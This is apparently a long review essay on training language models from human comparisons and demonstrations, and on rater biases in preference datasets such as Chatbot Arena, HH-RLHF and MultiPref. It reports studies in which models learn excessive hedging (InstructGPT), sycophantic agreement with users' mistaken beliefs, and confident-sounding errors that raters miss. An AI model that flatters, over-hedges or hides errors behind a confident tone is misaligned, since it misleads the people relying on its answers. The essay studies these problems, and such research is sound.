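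It is hard to say whether that third was a bias. Raters' scores rose most for coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes, and covering more usually takes more words. But the reward model did favor length more than people did. People were asked to edit summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, the 6.7 billion parameter reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time, the same as human judges. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it 66% of the time and human judges 76%.

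The two Reddit models were also tested on news articles, though neither had trained on news summaries. Raters gave the comparison-trained model an average of 5.25 out of 7 and the imitation-only model 4.41. Their summaries averaged 175 and 127 characters, respectively. Longer summaries scored higher for both models, by 0.87 points per extra 100 characters for the comparison-trained model and 0.38 for the imitation-only model. At those rates, the 48-character difference would account for between a fifth and a half of the gap in scores. A third model, trained directly on news summaries, scored 5.40, but its summaries averaged 300 characters. The comparison-trained model came close to that score on an unfamiliar task with much shorter summaries, which is hard to explain by length alone.

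### From summaries to assistants

InstructGPT applied the same method to any written request. In its best-known result, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3 billion parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175 billion parameter GPT-3. That GPT-3 had been trained on neither comparisons nor demonstrations, so the result shows the benefit of training on human feedback in general, but not which of the two helps more.

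More usefully, Ouyang and colleagues compared two models of 175 billion parameters, one trained only on demonstrations and the other on demonstrations and then comparisons. Raters preferred the second about 73% of the time. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples of good behaviour in its prompt 71% of the time.

Even the 73% does not isolate the effect of comparisons, because the two kinds of data covered different prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 demonstration prompts, and OpenAI's customers supplied the other 1,430. Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 comparison prompts and all 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning. The final test also used customers' prompts, so InstructGPT had been trained on many more prompts like those in the test, which may explain some of its advantage. The demonstration-only model had also benefited a little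 from comparisons, because the team used reward model scores to choose which version of it to keep. This smaller effect would have reduced InstructGPT's advantage.

InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much. When a user asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told raters to reward answers that admitted the limits of the model's knowledge. The reward model may then have learned to reward hedging of every kind.

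Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, came closest to testing comparisons by themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they skipped the demonstration stage and started from a model trained to behave as if a few example dialogues always came before the conversation, a step they describe as much like ordinary prompting. Crowdworkers then chatted with the models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in conversations about everyday tasks and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, where the developers trained the model towards the other reply. The final models learned from about 162,000 of these choices.

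Crowdworkers clearly preferred the trained models to the starting model. This shows that comparisons can improve a model a lot without a large set of demonstrations, though Bai and colleagues did not train a model on demonstrations as a baseline. The labels were also noisy, as the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

More comparisons made the reward model more accurate, but with diminishing returns, since each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had found a gain of about 1.1 points per doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. That eightfold increase therefore added a little over 3 points, and one more point would have required another 64,000 comparisons.

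The choice of answers to compare mattered as well as the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only answers from the earliest model and the other using a mixture of these and answers from later, better models. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. This supports the argument that comparisons are most useful when raters see the model's current mistakes. Better answers are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the earliest answers but only 67% of choices between the latest.

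### Writing better than the writers

Meta made the strongest case that comparisons raise the limit on how well a model can write. For its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, it collected 27,540 demonstrations and then 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for each demonstration. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many on the team at first preferred demonstrations because each one holds more information. They changed course after checking 180 examples by hand and finding that the model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote. More demonstrations of the same quality would therefore have added little.

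The team's explanation is partly that people differ less in how they compare answers than in how well they write them. A model that imitates human writers learns their bad answers along with the good ones, and at best matches the most skilled writers. With comparisons, they argued, the reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores, and training removes them. The model also tries out answers that no writer would have produced, and raters can recognise the good ones.

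Llama 2's results fit this account without proving it. Low-scoring answers disappeared over successive versions of the model, but training on a reward raises such scores whether or not the account is right. Meta also didn't train another model on a large number of extra demonstrations to see how it compared. The reward model's accuracy is better evidence. It predicted 81% of raters' choices when they had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% when they were unsure or saw almost no difference. Comparisons of this kind are well suited to removing clearly bad answers, but much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

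Up to the fourth version, Meta's team trained the model only by best-of-n selection and imitation. They used human comparisons to pick the best of several answers the model had generated, then trained the model to imitate it. The comparisons were in effect producing new demonstrations from the model's own answers. Because this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, the gain doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

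Whether a model trained on comparisons surpasses human writers depends on the writers. Reddit posters summarize their own posts for free and in a hurry, so beating them is a weak test. Bai and colleagues set a harder one by hiring people with a record of successful writing work to compose ideal conversations. Crowdworkers preferred one model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time, and preferred those of a model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time.

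Bai and colleagues advise caution about this result. Many of the writers' prompts were easy, and for each prompt the researchers drew 17 answers from each model and used the one with the middle score instead of the first. Raters also seldom checked facts, and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. One reply about the origin of the word "gaol" contained small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book. They concluded that once a model's errors are subtle enough, raters stop penalising them. Comparisons may then let a model surpass its teachers in every quality that raters can see without making it more accurate.

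### What a comparison costs

The founding projects collected very different amounts of the two kinds of data:

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | about 117,000, written by posters for their own use | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 prompts with answers | rankings for 33,207 prompts, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | a few example dialogues | about 162,000 |
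| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 |

Careful comparisons take time. Stiennon and colleagues say that theirs took thousands of hours of raters' work. Two thousand hours spread over 64,832 comparisons would come to almost two minutes each, and the real figure may be higher. Raters in that project wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. By contrast, the raters who watched short video clips for Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds. The answers in Meta's comparisons averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words, so reading two takes roughly a minute and a half, not counting the time spent judging them.

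None of these projects reports how much time or money a demonstration took relative to a comparison on the same prompt, but the length of the demonstrations gives a rough idea. Half of the answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote to prompts from contractors were 18 tokens or shorter. Writing a dozen words may well be quicker than reading and ranking nine answers. Their answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, and for these the advantage probably shifts towards comparisons. That advantage should grow as answers get longer, since writing a good page takes far longer than reading two.

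Even if each comparison is cheap, a developer would have to test whether comparisons are a better use of money than careful demonstrations, by spending half a budget on each and training a model on each set of data. Stiennon and colleagues considered this test but didn't run it, because they judged that collecting enough high-quality demonstrations to match their raters' hours would be prohibitively expensive. Their imitation-only models had learned from summaries that posters wrote for their own purposes, while the comparisons came from trained and supervised raters. Part of the difference between the models could therefore come from how much care people took.

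The reinforcement-learning stage also took about twelve times as much computing as training on demonstrations. For the 175 billion parameter model, the figures were 60 and 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues call this modest because the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640, and they argue that human feedback was a better use of resources than a larger model. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that comparisons were a better use of resources than demonstrations.

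### When a few demonstrations are enough

Other work suggests that developers can get good results from demonstrations if they choose them well. Meta's team found that its model improved when they replaced millions of examples from outside sources with several thousand better ones. *LIMA* (2023) trained a strong language model on just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and no comparisons, and the model's answers competed with those of other chatbots on a wide range of prompts. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world, so it must have learned most of what it knew from its original training on text, while the demonstrations mainly taught it how to answer.

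*LIMA* also reports two limits. Choosing and writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort, so the method is hard to scale up. The model was also less reliable than commercial products. It usually answered well, but an unlucky random sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Meta's team credits comparisons with removing such weak answers. The two results may be compatible if a small set of excellent demonstrations sets the quality of a typical answer and comparisons improve the worst ones.

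Demonstrations have another advantage when the aim is to please one person, because a reward model trained on many people's comparisons would tend to average out individual tastes. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) adapted a model to individual users from a handful of examples of each person's writing. Their method assumes that the user would prefer each example to the model's attempts at the same task, which turns a few demonstrations into many comparisons without asking anyone to choose.

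### Telling the model what to change

A rater can also explain what is wrong with an answer. Like rubrics and automatic checks, a written comment identifies the property that matters. If the model replies "Ten minutes" to the question about boiling an egg, a rater might write that the answer should also cover soft yolks. If the rater only voted for another answer, the model would have to learn this from many examples.

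*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) tested written feedback on summaries. People commented on a model's summaries, the model revised them, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. Combining written feedback with comparisons produced better summaries than using either alone. This is evidence that the two carry different information, and that a developer who collects only comparisons misses some of what raters know.

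Meta later combined comparisons and demonstrations in a single task. For some prompts, the data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) ranks three answers: an edited answer first, then the answer the rater had chosen, then the rejected one. The edited answer works as a demonstration, but the rater made it by revising the model's text instead of writing from scratch. The difference between the edited and chosen answers also shows which words needed to change, which an ordinary comparison between two separate answers doesn't.

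### Learning from pairs of weak answers

More recent experiments test how good the answers in a comparison need to be. The researchers paired an answer from a larger language model with one from a smaller model of the same family, and labelled the larger model's answer as better without asking people to rank them. The results therefore concern what a model can learn from pairs and provide no information about human raters.

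*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train Tülu 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on comparisons whose preferred answers came from models with only 3 billion. With one of these smaller models as the source, Tülu 3 scored 0.4 points higher on average across a set of benchmarks than with its standard preference data, whose preferred answers came from much stronger models. In another run, its accuracy on school math problems rose by 5.5 points, although the model that wrote the preferred answers was worse than Tülu 3 at those problems.

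A model trained to imitate these answers would have copied weaker work. The pairs helped because the model could learn how to improve from the difference between a poor answer and a worse one, much as rankings of mediocre Atari recordings had helped in the work of Brown and colleagues. This is the clearest evidence from language models that comparisons can help a model do better than its examples.

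A later study found that this often fails. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from an existing dataset in which many models had written the answers and another language model had judged them. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, again preferring the larger model's answer. They then trained the same 1 billion parameter model on each version, and repeated the second test with several different pairs:

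| Test | Change with many models and a judge | Average change with a single pair |
|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | +7.8 | −0.3 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | +4.5 | +0.3 |
| Competition mathematics | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| School mathematics | +6.3 | +0.5 |
| Average | +4.8 | −0.1 |

Results were similar for six other models. The original data improved the average score of all six. Answers from one pair made three of them worse, and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

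Curci and colleagues trace the failure to habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who knew nothing about quality could then guess the label by picking the answer with bullet points, and tossing a coin when both or neither had them. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of preferred and rejected answers that have the feature, and the two models write independently, this guess is right with probability

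$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert,$$

which here is 75%. A larger dataset doesn't reduce this figure, because every new pair comes from the same two models. The average can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in essays, the two gaps may cancel out overall, but a model that can tell mathematics from essays can still exploit both.

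The training runs fit this explanation. Models trained on answers from a single pair separated preferred from rejected answers more accurately and by wider margins, but did worse on the benchmarks. A simple classifier that saw only style features could also tell the two kinds of answer apart, very well for some tasks.

Using more models to write the answers recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested, even when the researchers still labelled the pairs by model size and used no judge. With more models, a stylistic trait appears sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it predicts the label less well. But if stronger models share a trait, such as writing longer answers, that trait will still predict the label however many models contribute. Human raters can break that link by choosing a shorter answer when it is better, provided they don't favour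 length themselves.

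## Preference datasets: what raters chose

Researchers can test whether raters prefer longer answers by analysing comparisons that raters have already made. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of these comparisons, made by hired crowdworkers, experts and people trying out a chatbot. Most analyses measure some properties of both answers in each pair, then check which differences predict the rater's choice. The results are fairly consistent on formatting and on agreement with the user, but conflict on refusals, humour and length.

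### From votes to coefficients

Suppose a rater chooses between two answers about boiling eggs. Answer A is 20 words longer than answer B, has a bulleted list where B has none, and is equally friendly. A researcher records the differences as 20, 1 and 0, does the same for thousands of other pairs, and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

Each $d$ is a difference between the two answers, each $w$ is the weight of that difference, and $a$ accounts for any tendency to pick whichever answer comes first. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of a few named properties in place of the reward model's score. This version usually predicts choices less accurately than a reward model does, but its weights are easy to interpret.

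Researchers often report a weight $w$ as an odds ratio, which is $e^w$. For example, in MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by crowdworkers and experts, raters chose the longer answer 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026, *BA-DPO*). The longer answer's odds of winning were therefore 73 to 27, or 2.7 to 1. With no preference either way, the odds would have been 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 2.7.

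An odds ratio multiplies the odds that an answer would otherwise have of being chosen. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a ratio of 2.7 raises the favoured one's chance from 50% to 73%. If its chance was already 90% (odds of 9 to 1), the same ratio raises it to 96% (24 to 1). A ratio of 1 means the property makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it makes an answer less likely to be chosen.

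The 73% alone is weak evidence that raters like length, but a regression on several properties can help. If longer answers also tend to have more lists, a regression that includes both can estimate the effect of a list at equal length. But it can only account for properties that someone has measured.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues used a regression of this kind to study why chatbots flatter people. They analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its assistant more helpful. A language model labelled the answers for properties such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose.

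Raters may have had good reason to choose answers that agreed with the user, since users are often right. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which the user held a mistaken belief. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that endorsed the mistake over a correct one. A preference for accuracy can't explain those choices, but persuasion might, since a rater who doesn't know the subject may believe the better-written answer.

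The raters on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, are visitors who type any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used about 5,200 of these votes, covering ten kinds of task and a separate group of unsafe requests. They compared the answers on 29 properties, nearly all of them scored by OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and fitted a separate regression for each kind of request.

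When users expressed an opinion, an answer's support for it was the strongest predictor of their vote. When their question contained a mistake or a bias, they cared little whether the answer corrected it. Admitting a limit was among the three least popular properties in all nine groups of requests that Li and colleagues highlight. The preference for agreement therefore appears among both Anthropic's crowdworkers and unpaid voters.

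Users were also forgiving of errors. The regression predicts that, between two otherwise equal answers, users would choose the one with fewer severe errors 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, where 50% means no preference. When GPT-4-Turbo chose, the figure for severe errors was 76%. That comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo, because the same model had determined what counted as an error. Still, people who ask a question because they don't know the answer are unlikely to spot mistakes in the response.

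### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Both of these studies could find only the properties that researchers had listed in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find 32 recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. About four of these apply to any one pair. A language model described the differences in words, and the team used regression to estimate how each one related to raters' choices, controlling for the difference in word count. They did this for seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code.

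Some of the effects at equal length, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Who chose | Property of the answer | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
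| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Raters encouraged to discuss contentious topics | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Raters encouraged to discuss contentious topics | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Users voting on comments | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Users voting on comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

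Each figure is an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the property than its rival, minus its chance when it has less, in percentage points. If the two answers are otherwise even, +19 means the formatted answer wins about 60% of the time, and −31 means the refusal wins about 35% of the time.

Raters across the datasets preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other property in the comparison. Dwelling on harms and drawbacks helped on Reddit, an exception to the preference for agreeable answers, but hurt in Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instructions as PRISM's.

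The datasets conflict over harmful requests partly because they record preferences differently. In Chatbot Arena, the visitor who types a harmful request also casts the vote, and usually wants an answer. In Anthropic's data, the crowdworker picks the more harmful reply to such a request, and the other reply is labelled as preferred. The same person could therefore produce opposite labels in the two datasets.

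Whether raters reward assertiveness depends on the subject. Reddit users preferred unqualified answers, and HH-RLHF's raters disliked uncertainty. PRISM's raters, who discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, marked down definitive opinions, but marked down refusals to give any opinion even more. They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the question and stay balanced, whereas a simple factual question doesn't call for balance.

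Developers often mix such datasets, and a single reward model then has to fit contradictory votes. Votes can also conflict within one dataset. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

### Relabelling harmful votes

Movva and colleagues also used the result on refusals to change what a reward model learns. They selected the Chatbot Arena votes in which one answer most clearly refused a request, while the other often supplied unsafe content. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these votes, then trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the data with and without the swaps.

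On a safety test where guessing would give 25%, the model trained on the original votes was right 8.9% of the time. After 1,000 swaps, this rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other skills, including mathematics and following instructions. The two releases of Chatbot Arena data held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a very small share of the votes had a large effect on safety.

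The swaps also changed the chatbots' ranking. The ratings of 16 out of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning. However, the new labels replace the voters' preferences with the researchers' own view of which requests a chatbot should refuse. Most developers would probably share that view in the clearest cases, but it doesn't come from the votes.

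### Counting words and Markdown

MultiPref has some of the clearest length statistics because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Raters favored longer answers, but how much longer hardly mattered. Ferrara and colleagues found that the longer answer won about 71% of the time when it had at least 1.25 times as many words as the other, and 74% when it had at least three times as many. If raters simply preferred more words, the advantage should have grown more. They may have been responding to something that comes with moderate extra length, such as covering a second case, or the effort of reading much longer answers may have offset some of the appeal of their extra content.

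Markdown had almost the same advantage as length. In the 26% of judgments where only one answer used Markdown, that answer won by 2.7 to 1. The two advantages probably overlap, since answers with headings and lists are often long.

The difference in HH-RLHF is much smaller. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that preferred texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words. These averages appear to cover whole conversations, including the earlier turns that both versions share. Since the shared turns add the same length to both, the final replies also differ by about three words, which is a larger fraction of their length.

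The average length gap between chosen and rejected replies can also be small because opposite preferences cancel out. HH-RLHF combines comparisons for helpfulness, where a fuller reply may win, with comparisons for harmlessness, where a short refusal may win. Length still helps predict choices. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the length of each reply as an extra input, it predicted 75% of choices correctly instead of 72%.

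Nearly all of this evidence is in English. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website modelled on Chatbot Arena. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, mostly from French speakers and all unpaid. They warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or fuller of emojis even when the information is no better, and that some may not read both answers carefully. They give no figures for length or formatting, but they publish the votes, so others could check whether the English results hold in French.

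### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its votes, with one strength $s$ for each chatbot. In 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, wanted to know why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the team added differences in style to the ranking formula:

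$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

The $d$ terms are differences in length and Markdown formatting between the two answers. Fitting all the terms together gives each model the strength it would have if its answers matched its rivals' in style. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that gap, 0.16 remains, and the adjusted win rate is 54%.

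The style weights come from comparing votes on the same two models, A and B, across different questions. A might write a much longer answer than B to one question and a shorter one to the next. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, A's general quality can't explain that pattern, so length gets a positive weight.

Arena found that length was the dominant style factor and Markdown had secondary effects. Adjusting for style changed the ranking, and LMSYS offered this as the answer to both of its puzzles. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the adjustment to emoji counts and how positive an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

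Markdown's minor role here contrasts with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found in votes from the same site. They controlled for length but not for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models also used more Markdown, some of the 19 points would reflect the quality of those models. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the two analyses covered different questions.

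Adjusting for length can overcorrect. If a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, and users prefer them for that reason, removing the effect of length also removes credit for completeness. The adjusted ranking is therefore a second estimate with its own errors, to be read alongside the original.

### Votes in which longer answers did not win

Prolific, a company that sells access to study participants, obtained a different result for length. In its HUMAINE project, people from the general population of the UK and the US talk to two unnamed models about something that matters to them and then say which they prefer. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, analyses 49,383 of these votes on 51 models. Language models scored the properties of the conversations. Each odds ratio below is for a difference of one standard deviation:

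| Property | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The third column comes from the same kind of formula that Arena uses to estimate models' strengths after removing the effect of style. Prolific instead uses it to estimate the effect of each property after removing the effect of the models' strengths. On that measure, longer answers did slightly worse, sycophantic ones did slightly better, and achieving the user's goal mattered most of the three. Answers whose confidence matched the evidence also did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.91), which fits the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF.

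Controlling for model strength cuts the estimated effect of sycophancy by about 60% on the logarithmic scale. Prolific attributes this to weak models happening to be more sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so that should have made sycophancy look less successful in the pooled votes. The pooled figure would be too high if the models that win more often also scored higher for sycophancy, perhaps because the scoring models scored warmth as flattery. The smaller estimate doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

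Prolific also ranked the models with the effects of length, sycophancy and unfounded confidence removed. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one (a correlation of 0.99), though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. Even if a preference for flattery barely changes a ranking, it can still affect training, because a model trained on the votes would learn to flatter.

Prolific has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the public has better taste than AI researchers assume, and outsiders can't check the scores because it doesn't release the conversations. The sycophancy result is somewhat more credible because it is less convenient for a company that supplies human judgements. The score for achieving the user's goal is the least certain, because a language model reading the conversation can miss the same confident mistake that fooled the user, and would then count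 a persuasive answer as successful.

### Why the results on length differ

Payment doesn't explain the conflict, because longer answers won among both the paid crowdworkers and experts who judged MultiPref and the unpaid visitors to Chatbot Arena. The adjustment for model strength doesn't explain it either. Arena also makes that adjustment and still finds that length matters more than other aspects of style, while Prolific's figure for verbosity is below 1 even without the adjustment.

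The difference between single answers and conversations may partly explain why the preference for length varies. Li and colleagues used only single exchanges, and length was among users' three favourite properties for advice, chat and factual questions. HUMAINE's participants vote after talking to both models. In a conversation, users can ask a follow-up question if an answer is too short, while long answers become tiring over several turns. HH-RLHF is also mostly conversations, and its length gap is tiny. But Chatbot Arena includes conversations too, and none of these studies had the same raters judge both formats.

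Length may also be a weaker sign of quality in answers from newer models. A short answer from a weak model in 2023 may often have left out something important. If both answers cover what the user needs, another paragraph adds little. Some of HUMAINE's participants complained about "walls of text". Arena could test this explanation by estimating its length coefficient separately for each year and checking whether it has fallen.

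The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Ferrara and colleagues counted words. Prolific calls its measure "verbosity", and two of its results look odd for a word count. Only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the two. With an odds ratio so close to 1, nearly half should have been, unless the measure treated most pairs as ties. Verbosity also had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal (−0.02), although longer answers often contain more useful information.

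Both results would make sense if a language model had scored wordiness on a coarse scale, marking an answer as verbose when it used more words than its content needed. An answer that was long because it was complete would then get credit for achieving the goal. This would mean that raters choose answers that contain more but don't reward padding. Researchers could test this on MultiPref, whose answers are public, by scoring wordiness as well as counting words.

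### What correlation cannot show

Even when an effect is large, its label can be misleading about what raters disliked. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower at equal length. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so raters were probably rejecting answers that wandered off topic. As a group they were not hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on their votes could give lower scores to answers about sustainability even when a user asks about it.

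A regression can't control for a property that nobody measured. Arena describes its analysis of sentiment as observational and notes that positive answers might just be better. Asking a language model why raters chose an answer doesn't solve the problem. Prolific had a model explain a set of choices, turned the explanations into new properties, and had the conversations scored again without revealing which answer had been chosen. Adding these properties made the predictions 1.4 points worse. Even Prolific's best predictors were right only about 66% of the time.

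The absence of an effect also doesn't show that raters are indifferent. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, we can't tell from the votes whether raters care about formality. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that researchers had told to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. Raters with the same instructions were therefore choosing between answers that differed in different ways.

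Knowing who cast each vote makes it possible to measure how raters' biases differ, but not how large each bias is. Suppose one rater leans towards Markdown by 1.3 on the logarithmic scale and another by 0.7. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can determine the difference of 0.6 between two such raters, provided enough of the raters have judged the same pairs. Votes can't determine how much of the 0.7 that both raters share is bias, because different answers predict every vote equally well. Markdown may really be worth 0.7 to a reader, in which case the second rater is unbiased, or it may be worth nothing, in which case both are biased.

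Finding out whether a property itself changes raters' choices takes an experiment with counterfactual pairs.

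## Experiments on raters: changing one property of an answer at a time

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* that correctness and plausibility were both among the best predictors of people's votes on mathematical and logical questions. An answer is plausible if it sounds right, whether or not it is.

An experiment can isolate the effect of one property by using a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ only in that property. For example, researchers could randomly assign raters to see either "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" or "I'm not certain, but maybe seven minutes for a soft yolk" next to the same rival answer. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of good and bad cooks, apart from chance. If the first version wins 70% of the time and the second 50%, the added doubt caused the difference.

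Changing only the tone of an answer is as hard as changing only its length. Researchers usually ask a language model to write the different versions, and a model told to sound unsure may also write less, leave out facts or decline to answer. It helps to know what else changed and whether those changes would have raised or lowered the result.

### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss mistakes. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave them hidden instructions to write either hesitantly, as if they didn't know the topic, or with authority, as if they knew it very well. For comparison, the models also did the tasks without any instruction about tone.

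One group of hired raters scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Another group marked whether it contained various kinds of error, and had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also examined a sample of the answers themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out refusals, these shares of answers had a factual error:

| Tone | According to hired raters | According to the researchers |
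|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet raters marked the fewest in them. Raters marked more than half as many errors as the researchers found in hesitant answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The hesitant instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When one model was told to explain hesitantly how to make sloe gin, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead.

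These changes don't explain the result, because if raters had noticed a fixed share of the errors, they would have marked more of them in the assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues' own count is weaker evidence, since it covers only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone and they don't claim that it is strictly unbiased.

Hesitant answers also got the lowest scores for overall quality, while assertive ones scored slightly higher than answers written without instructions. Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way. Raters marked errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex ones (18.6% against 25.0%).

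Raters may miss errors in confident answers because they form an overall impression first, which then affects how they judge the details. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers under the wrong prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt doesn't make an answer's facts false.

### Expressions of doubt

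Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, avoided changing the content of answers by leaving the answers out. They gave 106 hard trivia questions about capital cities to 25 people in the US, showing only the opening words of a chatbot's reply to each question, such as "I think it's". People decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later.

People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when its opening expressed certainty, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They trusted a plain opening such as "The answer is" nearly as much as an expression of certainty, so they seem to take the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence.

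This experiment measured trust in a single reply, not preference between two answers. To study preferences, Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of doubt and certainty in four public datasets. Both were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47% for doubt, 2.95% against 2.72% for certainty). Raters therefore seem to have disliked doubt without favouring emphatic certainty over a plain statement. But the differences are small, and the counts show only a correlation. Models may hedge most on the questions they answer worst, so raters may have rejected those answers for their quality rather than their hedging.

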